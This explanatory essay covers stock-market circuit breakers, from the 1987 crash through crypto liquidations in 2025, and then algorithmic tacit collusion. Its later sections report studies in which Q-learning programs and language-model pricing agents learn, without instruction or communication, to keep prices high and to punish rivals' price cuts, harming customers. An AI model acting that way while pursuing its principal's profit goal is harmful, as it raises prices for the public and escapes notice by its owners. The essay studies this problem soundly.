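On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index lost 508 points, or 22.6% of its value, according to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers*. This is still its largest one-day percentage fall. Very little software traded on its own then, but many large investors followed the same kind of rule. Their strategy, portfolio insurance, limited a fund's losses by selling share-index futures as prices fell. Fund managers used a formula to decide how much to sell, and people telephoned the orders to the trading floor.

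Suppose a fund using portfolio insurance holds $100 million of shares and sells $2 million of futures for every 1% fall. One fund hardly affects the price. But 600 of them sell $1.2 billion, and if that pushes the price down by another 1%, all 600 have to sell again. Any fund could stop, but it would then be unprotected while the other 599 kept selling. Economists still disagree about how much of the 1987 crash this loop explains, partly because shares also collapsed in countries where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance.

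A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady investigated the crash and concluded that exchanges should agree on halts in advance rather than depend on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The American exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988 and have redesigned them several times, as the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) recounts.

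| Year | First halt | Second halt | Third halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow down 250 points (then 12%): one hour | Down 400 points (19%): two hours | None |
| 1997 | Down 350 points (about 5%): 30 minutes | Down 550 points (about 8%): one hour | None |
| 1998 | Down 10%: one hour if before 2 p.m. | Down 20%: two hours if before 1 p.m. | Down 30%: rest of the day |
| 2012 | S&P 500 down 7%: 15 minutes | Down 13%: 15 minutes | Down 20%: rest of the day |

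The exchanges first set the thresholds in points, so as the Dow rose, smaller percentage falls could reach them. On 27 October 1997 a fall of only 4.5% stopped trading for half an hour. The Dow then lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff later noted that the Dow had fallen at least 4.5% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and found little sign that buyers had been running out. The consensus was that the thresholds were too low and too close together, and that the prospect of an early close may have added to the selling.

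The exchanges responded with much wider thresholds, which failed to halt trading in the crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow fell about 9% that afternoon, just short of the 10% needed for a halt. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the first halt did not apply after 2:30 p.m.

### Price bands for single shares

After 2010 the exchanges also adopted a rule for individual shares, called limit up-limit down. It keeps trades on every exchange within the same band around the share's recent price. The middle of the band is the reference price, the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The reference price changes only when a new average differs from it by at least 1%. According to the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), the band normally extends 5% either way for large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10% for most others. Shares that cost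 $3 or less have wider bands.

For a large company with a reference price of $25, the rule works like this.

1. Nobody may trade the share below $23.75 or above $26.25.
2. Heavy selling uses up every offer to buy at $23.75 or more. The cheapest offer to sell is now 1,000 shares at exactly $23.75, which puts the share in a limit state.
3. For the next 15 seconds, buyers can still take those shares. If they take all 1,000, or the sellers cancel, trading continues.
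4. If any of the 1,000 shares are still on offer after 15 seconds, the exchange that listed the company declares a pause of five minutes, which applies on all exchanges.
5. Traders send in orders during the pause. The listing exchange then matches them in an auction at a single price, and trading resumes with a new band.

The fifteen-second limit state is long enough for other firms' software to detect a bargain, and the five-minute pause gives people time to check for news. Only about one in nine of the 97,195 limit states in 2025 became a pause, but that still averaged 43 pauses a day, mostly in the shares of smaller companies.

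The band moves with the price, so it limits how fast a share can fall but not how far. A share can still lose half its value in a day if it falls gradually, but it cannot drop from $40 to a penny within minutes, as Accenture's did in 2010.

### 24 August 2015: nearly 1,300 pauses

The price bands had a severe test on the morning of Monday 24 August 2015, after a sell-off in Asia. SPY, the fund that follows the S&P 500, opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35, according to an SEC research note reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. By 9:40 it was back above its opening price. In the first 15 minutes, more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies fell at least 10% below Friday's close.

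InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading pauses. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares or other assets and trade like a single share. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports that an SEC commissioner cited an estimate of more than 1,000 pauses in these funds, about 85% of the total.

Arbitrageurs normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, but to do this they need to know what the holdings are worth. The New York Stock Exchange opens shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 that day it had opened only 38% of its companies in the S&P 500. Without reliable prices, arbitrageurs and market makers held back. The number of fund shares on offer near the best price was more than 90% below normal, and almost one fund in five fell by 20% or more.

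Gerig and Murphy found in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that the pauses resulted from a surge in trading together with a withdrawal of liquidity. The pauses did not create this shortage of buyers, but they probably prolonged it. An arbitrageur who bought a fund cheaply could not be sure of selling either the fund or the shares it held before one of them paused. Markets Media noted that pauses sometimes prevented a security from recovering after a sharp drop.

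The exchanges also reopened shares separately. If the listing exchange had not reopened a share after ten minutes, the others could resume trading it. The ICI, which represents investment funds, argued that this lack of coordination may have added to the volatility.

Meanwhile the market-wide breaker relied on the S&P 500 index, which still used Friday's closing prices for companies whose shares had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange. The index therefore fell by only 5.2%, although the current prices of the shares in SPY implied a fall of about 8%. With current prices, the index would probably have passed the 7% threshold that triggers a 15-minute halt of the whole market. A halt might have given the exchange time to open its remaining shares, although prices were recovering by 9:40 anyway.

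The exchanges then agreed to reopen together. Under the change described in the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017), they must all wait for the listing exchange to hold its auction, unless a technical fault prevents it. They must also have price bands in place before they resume trading.

The auctions also changed, under a common standard set out in the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2016). In the $25 example, the first auction may set a price between about $22.56 and $26.25. If it cannot fill every order to sell at the market price within that range, the pause lasts another five minutes and the lower limit drops to about $21.37. Each further extension lowers that limit by the same amount, but the upper limit stays at $26.25 so that the price can recover. NYSE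 Arca, the exchange that filed the proposal, also wanted to rule out later requests to cancel trades made in these auctions, which would spare buyers the uncertainty they faced in 2010.

The auctions seem to have helped in March 2020. After market-wide halts that month, two exchanges used the new price limits and extensions, but Nasdaq did not. Funds that reopened under the new procedure were less likely to pause again within half an hour. The exchanges list different funds, so this difference may not be due to the procedure alone. Nasdaq has since adopted the same procedure.

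### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell by 5% early in the afternoon. Its loss reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming.

On 7 January the market closed less than half an hour after it opened, and the first halt took up about half of that time. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

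The design was similar to the American one that failed in 1997. The two thresholds were close together, and the second closed the market for the day. The first was also easy to reach, since the CSI 300 had fallen by more than 5% on roughly ten days in 2015. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts contributed to volatility and delayed price discovery, the process by which trading brings a price into line with available information. Individual investors dominate trading in China, so the rush to sell did not depend on sophisticated software.

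Some selling would have happened without the breaker. Chinese shares kept falling after its suspension and lost more than a fifth of their value in January. But investors no longer had to sell within two minutes for fear that the market would close.

### How a halt can attract the price

Economists call this rush the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which it occurs even though nobody panics. In the model, some investors are more optimistic than others and borrow money to buy extra shares.

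Suppose an optimist owns $200 of shares and owes $100. While the market is open, she can sell a few shares each time the price drops, so that her debt never exceeds what she owns. During a halt she cannot sell, so she could not repay if the shares lost more than half their value before trading resumed. She therefore has to clear the debt before the halt by selling half of her shares. The buyers are more pessimistic than she is and will pay only a lower price.

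Other investors anticipate this. As the price nears the threshold, bad news reduces what the companies are worth and also makes the optimists' forced sale more likely, so the price reacts more strongly than it would without a breaker and reaches the threshold more often. According to a summary from MIT Sloan, the breaker also lowers the general level of prices in the model.

Chen and colleagues conclude that whether a breaker is harmful depends on why people trade. A halt prevents useful trades if people are trading to share risk, but it can protect them from their own errors if they are speculating on mistaken beliefs. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* uses another model and suggests triggering the halt when volatility, rather than the price, reaches a certain level. The magnet effect is then weaker, presumably because there is no fixed price that everyone is trying to sell above.

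Some evidence for the effect comes from China, where each share also has its own daily price limits. A few shares hit their upper limits while the market was collapsing. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that the pull of those upper limits strengthened as a market-wide halt became more likely. By one measure, the pull was six times as strong once the index came within 3% of the halt threshold. This suggests that traders hurried to finish trading before the halt, but the evidence comes from a small group of unusual shares. Chen and colleagues also report that market data support their model's predictions.

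### Four halts in March 2020

The current American circuit breakers first halted trading in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days within two weeks, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time.

| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | 8.0% down | 7.6% down |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | 9.6% down | 9.5% down |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | 12.2% down | 12.0% down |
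| 18 March | 12:56:17 | 9.8% down | 5.2% down |

The exchanges stopped more than 9,000 shares and funds each time, and every company in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. Coordination with the futures market was less precise. The New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call when a halt looked likely, and staff at the CME in Chicago stopped trading by hand when they heard the announcement. This took about a minute, and traders exchanged around 4,400 contracts in that time. The CME has since agreed to reopen its share-index futures five minutes before shares resume, so that investors can use futures prices as a guide.

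Some of the selling that month followed rules much like portfolio insurance. The Salem Center's *Why Markets Should Stay Open* (2020), by a former SEC official, describes funds that automatically reduce their holdings when volatility rises. One manager said this felt awkward but was the right way to limit risk. That may well be true for a single fund, but if many funds do it at once, their sales raise volatility and cause further sales. A 15-minute halt gives managers time to override the formula, but no single manager has a reason to do so if the others keep selling.

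The Working Group, which consisted of exchanges advised by trading firms, saw no evidence of a magnet effect, in which prices fall faster as they approach a threshold. It noted that the index fell 6.1% on 11 March without reaching the 7% threshold, and that it never reached the next threshold, 13%, after the four halts. This is a weak test, because a magnet effect need not carry prices all the way to a threshold every time.

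The March halts also provide little evidence about how the market behaves as it approaches the 7% threshold. On three of the four days, the index crossed the threshold within six minutes of opening, because investors were reacting to news from overnight or the weekend. On 16 March it took one second, which left no time for a rush. The market slid towards the threshold during the day only on 18 March, over about two hours, and one such day is too few to settle the question.

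### Judging a halt without seeing the alternative

The Working Group also concluded that the halts had calmed the market, since prices moved less from second to second after trading resumed. But prices usually calm down after a few extremely turbulent minutes even without a halt, and nobody can observe the same morning without one. The group also wrote in its summary that volatility returned to roughly its level in January, before the pandemic reached American markets. Its more detailed analysis shows this only for funds, while shares in companies remained about as volatile as on other days that spring.

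To get around this problem, researchers use difference-in-differences. They measure how much a paused share changes and subtract the change in similar shares that were not paused, which removes the effect of news that affected both groups. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, applied the method to Nasdaq's order book after the new rules for single shares took effect.

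*How effective are trading pauses?* found that traders' orders during a pause provided useful information about what the share was worth, which improved price discovery. After the pause, however, the price was more volatile and liquidity was worse, so the pauses did not "cool off" the market. An earlier version of the paper adds that pauses tended to interrupt price trends, which is valuable if programs reacting to one another cause the trend. Traders also behaved differently simply because they knew a pause was possible.

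Newer evidence from Japan is more favourable. Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, found that pauses on the Tokyo Stock Exchange reduced volatility afterwards and narrowed spreads. The benefits were largest for shares that people seldom trade, because a pause gives the few interested buyers time to arrive. They were smaller for volatile shares that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling, so pauses helped least in the conditions most like a crash.

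These comparisons are less reliable when the two groups are poorly matched. In the $25 example, a stock avoids the pause if somebody buys the last of the 1,000 shares within 15 seconds. A similar stock that pauses had no such buyer, and might have done worse even without the pause.

Market-wide halts are even harder to study, because every American share stops trading at once and none is left for comparison. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a difference-in-differences approach to study the halts of March 2020. Volatility and spreads were higher just after reopening, as Hautsch and Horvath had found for single shares, but trading volume rose and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The paper concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* is also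 favourable, but it comes from the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' industry body.

The return of buyers is probably the best evidence in favour of the halts. Higher volatility after a pause does not prove that the pause failed, because prices may jump when traders learn something and move quickly to a more accurate price. Prices may also be wrong in a calm market.

### October 2025: liquidations without a common halt

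Cryptocurrency exchanges operate around the clock in many countries, and no rule halts trading on all of them at once. On 10 October 2025, prices fell sharply after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China. Over about a day, the exchanges' software closed positions worth around $19 billion because traders no longer had enough money to cover possible losses.

Most of these positions were in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and never expire. A trader puts up a deposit, called collateral, and can take a position many times as large. For example, a trader with $1,000 of collateral might bet $10,000 on a rise in the price of bitcoin, and a 10% fall would use up all the collateral.

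To avoid bearing losses itself, the exchange runs a program called a liquidation engine, which closes the position before the trader's collateral is gone. Suppose it starts to sell when the price has fallen by 8%. In a liquid market, it may sell at an average of 9% below the starting price, which costs the trader $900. If the order book is nearly empty, the average sale may be at 13% below, for a loss of $1,300, of which the collateral covers only $1,000.

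The exchange first takes the missing $300 from an insurance fund. When that runs out, it turns to automatic deleveraging, which *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes as a last resort. The exchange picks a trader who bet $10,000 on a fall and closes that position against the losing one at 10% below the starting price. The trader gets $1,000 instead of $1,300, which makes up the missing $300. No further sale reaches the order book, so the losing account stops pushing the price down. But the trader may have made the bet to protect a bitcoin holding, and has now lost that protection in the middle of a crash.

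The dangerous loop comes earlier, when a forced sale lowers the price, uses up the next trader's collateral and sets off another forced sale. On Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes its liquidation rules, the liquidation engine closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes, according to *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026). This left deficits of $304.5 million. To cover them, Hyperliquid took $704.6 million from winning traders, more than twice the shortfall.

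*Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that several major exchanges resorted to automatic deleveraging during the October crash. Nearly all of them use a queue to choose which profitable traders' positions to close. A fairer method would spread the loss differently, but it would still act only after the price had collapsed. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* proposes watching for thin order books beforehand, and argues that they made the October crash predictable. That claim is easier to make in hindsight, but an exchange could use such a warning to demand more collateral while prices are still calm.

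The liquidation engines worked as the exchanges had designed them. An exchange could have switched its engine off, but it might then have been unable to pay its winning traders. Pausing trading while other exchanges stayed open would also have been risky, because customers could not have closed their positions and would have owed more at reopening if bitcoin kept falling. A pause across all exchanges would have avoided that problem, but nobody had the authority to order one.

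Traditional exchanges can also sort out losses afterwards. When the price of nickel soared in March 2022, the London Metal Exchange suspended trading and cancelled that day's trades. Many crypto traders have sole control of their assets, so an exchange often has no practical way to recover money from them later. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains that the exchange therefore needs a rule that a program can carry out immediately.

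### Which designs worked

The four episodes differ in more than their circuit breakers, so they can suggest which features matter but not measure how much.

| Episode | Threshold | Length of pause | Coordination | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 24 August 2015 | 5% or 10% for most single shares | At least 5 minutes | Exchanges stopped together but could reopen separately | 1,278 pauses, mostly in funds |
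| China, 4 and 7 January 2016 | 5%, then 7% for the market | 15 minutes, then the rest of the day | All shares stopped together | Two early closes in four days |
| US, March 2020 | 7%, then 13% and 20% for the market | 15 minutes at the first two levels | All shares together, futures a minute later | Four halts, none at 13% |
| Crypto, 10–11 October 2025 | None in common | None in common | None | About $19 billion of forced closures |

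A threshold should be large enough that ordinary bad days do not reach it. The S&P 500 has fallen by 7% during a day only 16 times since 1962, whereas China's first threshold would have stopped trading about once a month in 2015. The distance to the next threshold also matters. After a halt at 7%, American investors could expect much more trading before the next halt at 13%, whereas after China's first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day.

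The length of a pause should depend on its purpose. In 2010, five seconds were enough for the CME to gather buyers for a single futures contract, but people need minutes to find out why prices are falling and decide whether to change their instructions. A much longer halt keeps investors who need cash from selling, which gives them a stronger reason to sell before it begins. If a second halt would last for the rest of the day, the first can prompt investors to sell as soon as trading resumes.

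How trading reopens after a halt matters as much as the halt itself. Reopening with an auction keeps the first seller from driving the price down when the order book is empty. But in August 2015 many shares reopened before the market could value them properly. Extending the auction to give more buyers time to arrive, and allowing a lower price if they do not, addresses both a temporary shortage of buyers and a real fall in value.

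A halt has to cover the markets where people can trade the same thing. In 2010 sellers avoided the New York Stock Exchange's slowdown by trading elsewhere, and in 2015 an uncoordinated reopening left investors unsure which price to believe. The halts of March 2020 worked better because shares, options and futures all stopped, even though one link between those markets was a telephone call.

American exchanges have chosen a different design for trading at night, when there are fewer buyers. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) allows price bands of 20% for most shares between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., which the exchanges expected to introduce on 6 December 2026. Trading will not pause automatically when a price reaches the edge of its band. The listing exchange can still halt a share, but the halt will then last until the night session ends,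 when more buyers are likely to be available. The exchanges plan to revise the bands once they have data from overnight trading.

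## Algorithms that learn to keep prices high without an agreement

Circuit breakers respond to large, sudden price moves, but competing programs can also do harm while prices hardly move, by settling at a level well above what competition would normally produce. Economists call this tacit collusion if the sellers neither agree on prices nor communicate. Antitrust law has mostly tolerated it, partly because authorities doubted that people could sustain it without talking to each other.

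Tacit collusion is an unusual candidate for a loss of control, because the owners of the pricing programs gain from it and can overrule their programs at any time. It harms customers, who are not the programs' principals. Customers normally influence prices by switching to a cheaper seller, which works only while some seller has a reason to charge less. If that reason disappears, the public loses aggregate control even though every owner keeps per-agent control.

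### How two programs learn to punish a price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Each firm sells its own version of a product that costs 1 to make, and in each period both programs choose one of 15 prices at the same time. A lower price attracts customers from the rival, but some still buy the more expensive product and some buy nothing. If each firm maximises only its profit for the current period, both charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93.

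This is another prisoner's dilemma. According to the paper's demand formula, each firm earns about 0.34 per period if both charge 1.93, and about 0.22 if both charge 1.47. But a firm that cuts its price to 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.93 earns 0.41 that period and leaves the rival with 0.20. Whether the cut pays in the long run depends on what the rival does next.

The programs start without any of this information. They use Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a score for every price in every situation, where a situation is the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 scores. A score estimates how much profit will follow, now and later, from choosing that price in that situation. After each period the program updates one score:

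new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this period + δ × best score in the new situation)

α is the weight given to the latest experience, and δ is the weight given to future profit. In the paper's main example, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95.

Suppose a high price and a price cut both have a score of 6 (the scores here are invented). The high price earns 0.34 and leads to a situation whose best score is 6.2, so its score rises to 6.03. The price cut earns 0.41 but leads to a situation where the rival usually charges less too and the best score is only 5.5, so its score falls to about 5.95. From then on the program chooses the high price, even though the cut earned more at the time.

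A program can learn to keep prices high only if it sometimes tries prices that look less profitable. At first it picks every price at random. In the main example, the share of random choices falls to 67% after 100,000 periods and to 2% after a million.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

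Δ is 0% when firms earn competitive profits and 100% when they earn the profits of a perfect cartel. It averaged 85% in the main example, where each firm earned a profit of about 0.32 per period, and between 70% and 90% under a wide range of learning settings. It was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. The first program also charged a low price in that period. Prices then climbed back gradually, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's total profit by 3 to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

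After a price cut, a low price has the highest score in both programs' tables, because each program has learned what usually follows a cut. Economists call the low-price response punishment, though neither program intends to punish the other.

### Slow learning and failed learning

Programs can also charge high prices because they have learned badly. Calvano and colleagues discuss an experiment by Waltman and Kaymak (2008) in which learning programs kept prices high by holding back output, even when they had no memory of their rivals' past actions. A program without memory cannot punish its rivals, so the high prices were probably mistakes. A firm would soon replace software that made such mistakes, and the problem would disappear.

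Several tests count against this explanation for the 2020 results. Most of the profit gain disappeared when the researchers removed the programs' memory. The gain also fell to 16% when they lowered δ to 0.35, which made future profit matter much less. In about half of the sessions in the main example, each program's behaviour was the best possible response to the other's. On average, a program earned only 0.2% less profit than it could have, so a cleverer rival would have had little to exploit.

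The objection about speed is harder to answer. Under one typical setting, the programs needed 850,000 periods to settle down, or about eight years at five minutes a period. Profits begin to rise well before then, and firms could train their programs in simulations first. But much of what a program learns is specific to the rival it trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, but even a tenth of eight years is long in a market where costs and competitors change. The experiment proves that simple programs can learn to collude, but it is much weaker evidence that they do so in real markets.

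### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024). Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations used it, so they looked for structural breaks, dates on which a station's pricing behaviour changed abruptly. They counted a station as an adopter if several measures broke within about four weeks of one another. Roughly 30% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in mid-2017.

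Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy the software for a reason that also affects its profits, such as a new rival across the road. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions at brand headquarters to predict which stations would adopt. A brand's decision to adopt the software nationwide depends less on conditions near any one station.

Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins stayed the same if one adopted and rose if both did. In a 2020 draft, they estimated this rise at 28%, but they revised the estimate before publication.

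The pattern suggests that the effect came from programs responding to each other. If the software had only made stations better at judging demand, stations without competitors and lone adopters should have gained too. It is unclear how the programs responded. They may have learned to punish price cuts, or they may just have matched cuts so quickly that cutting stopped being worthwhile. The researchers also inferred adoption from behaviour, so they must have misclassified some stations.

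The market in which only one of two stations adopted algorithmic pricing is the interesting case for human control. If margins do not rise there, one owner in a fully automated market could probably bring prices down by going back to setting them by hand. Unlike the hundred trading firms, none of which could stop the fall in price alone, a petrol station owner may well be able to change the outcome alone, but doing so would mean giving up the higher margin.

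### Language models as pricing managers

The objection about speed largely doesn't apply to language models, because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two of them set prices in a market like the one in Calvano's experiment. Each model received plain instructions to maximise its firm's long-term profit. After every period it saw both prices and its own sales, but not the formula for demand. The instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation, or that the competitor was also a program. The models could communicate only through their prices, yet they quickly and consistently reached prices above the competitive level.

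The researchers then compared two versions of the instructions that differed only in a few lines. One repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price could bring in more sales. Both versions led to prices that were too high, but the one that repeated the profit goal led to higher prices and to profits close to those of a monopoly. A shop owner could write either version without knowing that the choice would affect what customers pay.

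Price wars also came up more often in the models' written reasoning under the version with higher prices. To test whether this reasoning influenced the prices, Fish and colleagues restarted the experiment from an earlier point and replaced a model's reasoning with a passage from another session about avoiding a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices. Inserting passages about undercutting the competitor had the opposite effect. The models also tended to respond to low prices with low prices for several periods, and this response faded over time, much as it did with the Q-learning programs.

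The study first appeared in January 2024. A revision from August 2026 reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and for firms that use different pricing algorithms. Better reasoning may not make collusion less likely. Fish and colleagues cite research on human managers in which those with stronger cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while the others started more price wars and earned less.

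These markets had few sellers, and no new competitors entered in response to the high profits, so the effect may not be as large in real markets. But firms have started to use the technology. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods, among the companies with generative AI pricing tools.

### Traders who hold back

A small group of well-informed traders on a stock exchange can gain in a similar way by trading less. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which only some traders know an asset's true value. When these traders buy, the price moves towards that value, which reduces their profit on every share they buy.

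In an invented example based on the paper's model, two traders know that a share priced at $10 is worth $13, and each share they buy raises the price by one cent. For simplicity, the example leaves out random trading by other people.

| | Shares each trader buys | Price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 100 | $12.00 | $100.00 |
| What the programs learned, approximately | 88 | $11.75 | $109.00 |
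| Perfect cartel | 75 | $11.50 | $112.50 |

Each trader in the cartel would be tempted to buy more, because one who bought 112 shares while the other kept to 75 would make about $127 and leave the other with about $85. The middle row matches the result in the paper's main market with little random trading, where the programs gained about three-quarters of what a cartel could gain over competition, though their profits were only about 10% above the competitive level. The price in the example also ends up $1.25 away from the true value instead of $1, so anyone who relies on it has worse information.

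Dou and colleagues used Q-learning programs as the traders and found that they learned to hold back in two ways. The first arises when there is little random trading and many investors trade without paying attention to news about the asset. The programs can then infer from the last price how aggressively the informed traders traded. They learn to hold back after a moderate price move and to trade aggressively after a large one, so a trader who buys too much sets off a short burst of aggressive trading that costs both traders money. The researchers call this mechanism "artificial intelligence". When they removed the last price from the programs' memory, the extra profit fell to zero.

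Heavy random trading makes the last price useless as a signal. The programs still trade cautiously, but because of a bias in how they learn, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity". Suppose a bold trade gains $50 or loses $30 with equal probability, for an average gain of $10, while a cautious trade always earns $8. After each trade, the program averages its old estimate for that kind of trade with the latest result. If it starts with an estimate of $10 for the bold trade and then loses $30, the estimate falls to −$10. The program switches to the cautious trade and seldom tries the bold one again, so the error persists. If the first result is a gain, the estimate rises to $30, but the program keeps making the bold trade and later losses correct the estimate. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. If every trader's program has this bias, they all trade cautiously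 and all profit.

Both mechanisms made prices less accurate and trading less liquid. In the market with little random trading, each program earned about 54 units of profit per period, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108. Collusion accounted for roughly 10 of those 108 units. These investors would have lost the rest anyway, because informed traders also profit under competition.

The financial writer Aaron Brown objected to the word "collusion" in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025), because collusion means a secret agreement and the programs had none. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the learning bias may not count as collusion under the definition Calvano's team used. The choice of word matters to a court, but it doesn't change how much investors lose.

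The more serious doubt is whether real traders' programs behave this way. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026), Goldstein argues that such experiments are quite credible because programs, unlike human volunteers, don't react to being in an experiment. But real markets may differ from the simulated one, where basic conditions never changed and the programs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle into stable behavior. At one trade per second, 20 million periods would take more than three years of ordinary trading days. Firms can train programs faster in simulations, though it is unclear whether programs trained separately would learn to compete less aggressively with each other.

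### Speculators that plan ahead

In a paper that Goldstein dates to 2025, the same three economists also studied programs that plan ahead instead of only reacting to past results. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* publicized the paper in October 2026. In the paper's simulations, some investors follow trends, buying when prices rise and selling when they fall.

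Suppose good news raises the true value of a share from $10 to $11. The speculators buy together and push the price to $12. Trend followers see the rise and buy too, and the speculators sell to them before the price returns to $11. The speculators could do the same in reverse after bad news.

Such a scheme is harder to sustain than holding back, as Dou (2026) explains in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*. Once the price is far too high, every speculator has a reason to sell before the others, but if the price never rises far, they have little means of punishing one who doesn't take part. The programs still found strategies that worked, without communicating, and these strategies made prices much less stable when trend following was strong.

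The principals here would have more reason to worry than the petrol station owners. A firm might tell its program to maximise profit and then find that the program, while following that instruction, had helped to manipulate a market. The firm could switch it off, but only after someone had recognised the pattern.

### Why a circuit breaker does not react

A circuit breaker compares the current price with a recent one, so it would miss two shops that have charged the same inflated price for a year. The informed traders who hold back make prices move less than they should, so prices are even less likely to reach the threshold. The exchange cannot tell from the price path that the true value was further away.

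Ordering a pause would not help much. Calvano and colleagues started their trained programs from every possible pair of prices. In 92% of sessions, the programs returned to their usual high prices from every starting pair. A pause leaves the scores in their tables unchanged, so the programs would probably resume pricing as before.

Planning speculators are a partial exception, because the swings they create could be large enough to trigger a halt. That might limit the damage that day, but a swing of the same size caused by real news would also trigger a halt.

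### Laws that look for an agreement

American law can deal more easily with competitors who share information through the same software. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The department alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their rents and leases, and that RealPage used this data to recommend rents to all of them. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and to train its models on private data only if the data is at least a year old. It also accepted a monitor but did not admit wrongdoing.

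New York and California passed laws on such software in October 2025. New York's law, in force since December 2025, prohibits landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices among owners. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers other industries as well. It applies to pricing algorithms that two or more parties use and that rely on competitors' data. It prohibits using or distributing these algorithms as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and pressuring others to adopt the algorithms' recommended prices.

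These measures are useful where they remove a channel between competitors, but the programs in the pricing experiments had no such channel. Each firm had its own program, which used only prices that any customer could see. Taking away private data would not have affected these programs, and a court would have found no agreement. The California law would probably not cover two petrol stations that bought different programs and used them independently, either.

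Authorities could hold firms responsible for what their software does even if nobody intended it. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But firms would find it hard to meet a duty to understand their software if a harmless-looking sentence in the instructions can raise prices. Banning instructions to collude would not help either, since the models in the experiment had received none.

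Calvano and colleagues suggest that software has a more practical advantage over people, since an authority can demand a copy and test it. The authority could force a price cut in a simulated market and observe the response, as the researchers did. But one firm's program may behave badly only when it competes with a particular rival's, so the authority would need to test the two together.

### Changing the market instead of the programs

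Other remedies make high prices less rewarding without requiring proof of who caused them. *Platform Design when Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) simulates an online marketplace that shows customers more of the products whose sellers cut their prices. This could help customers even when the sellers used learning programs, but the rules that worked best in the simulations took sellers' past behaviour into account and did not treat all sellers alike. A marketplace can impose such a rule on every seller at once, but it may be reluctant to if it takes a percentage of each sale and earns more when prices are higher.

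Adding competitors also reduces collusion, but only gradually. With four firms instead of two in Calvano's market, the programs still earned more than half of the possible gain from collusion. Letting one firm enter and leave at random reduced the programs' share of that gain to less than 60%, partly because the changing market was harder to learn.

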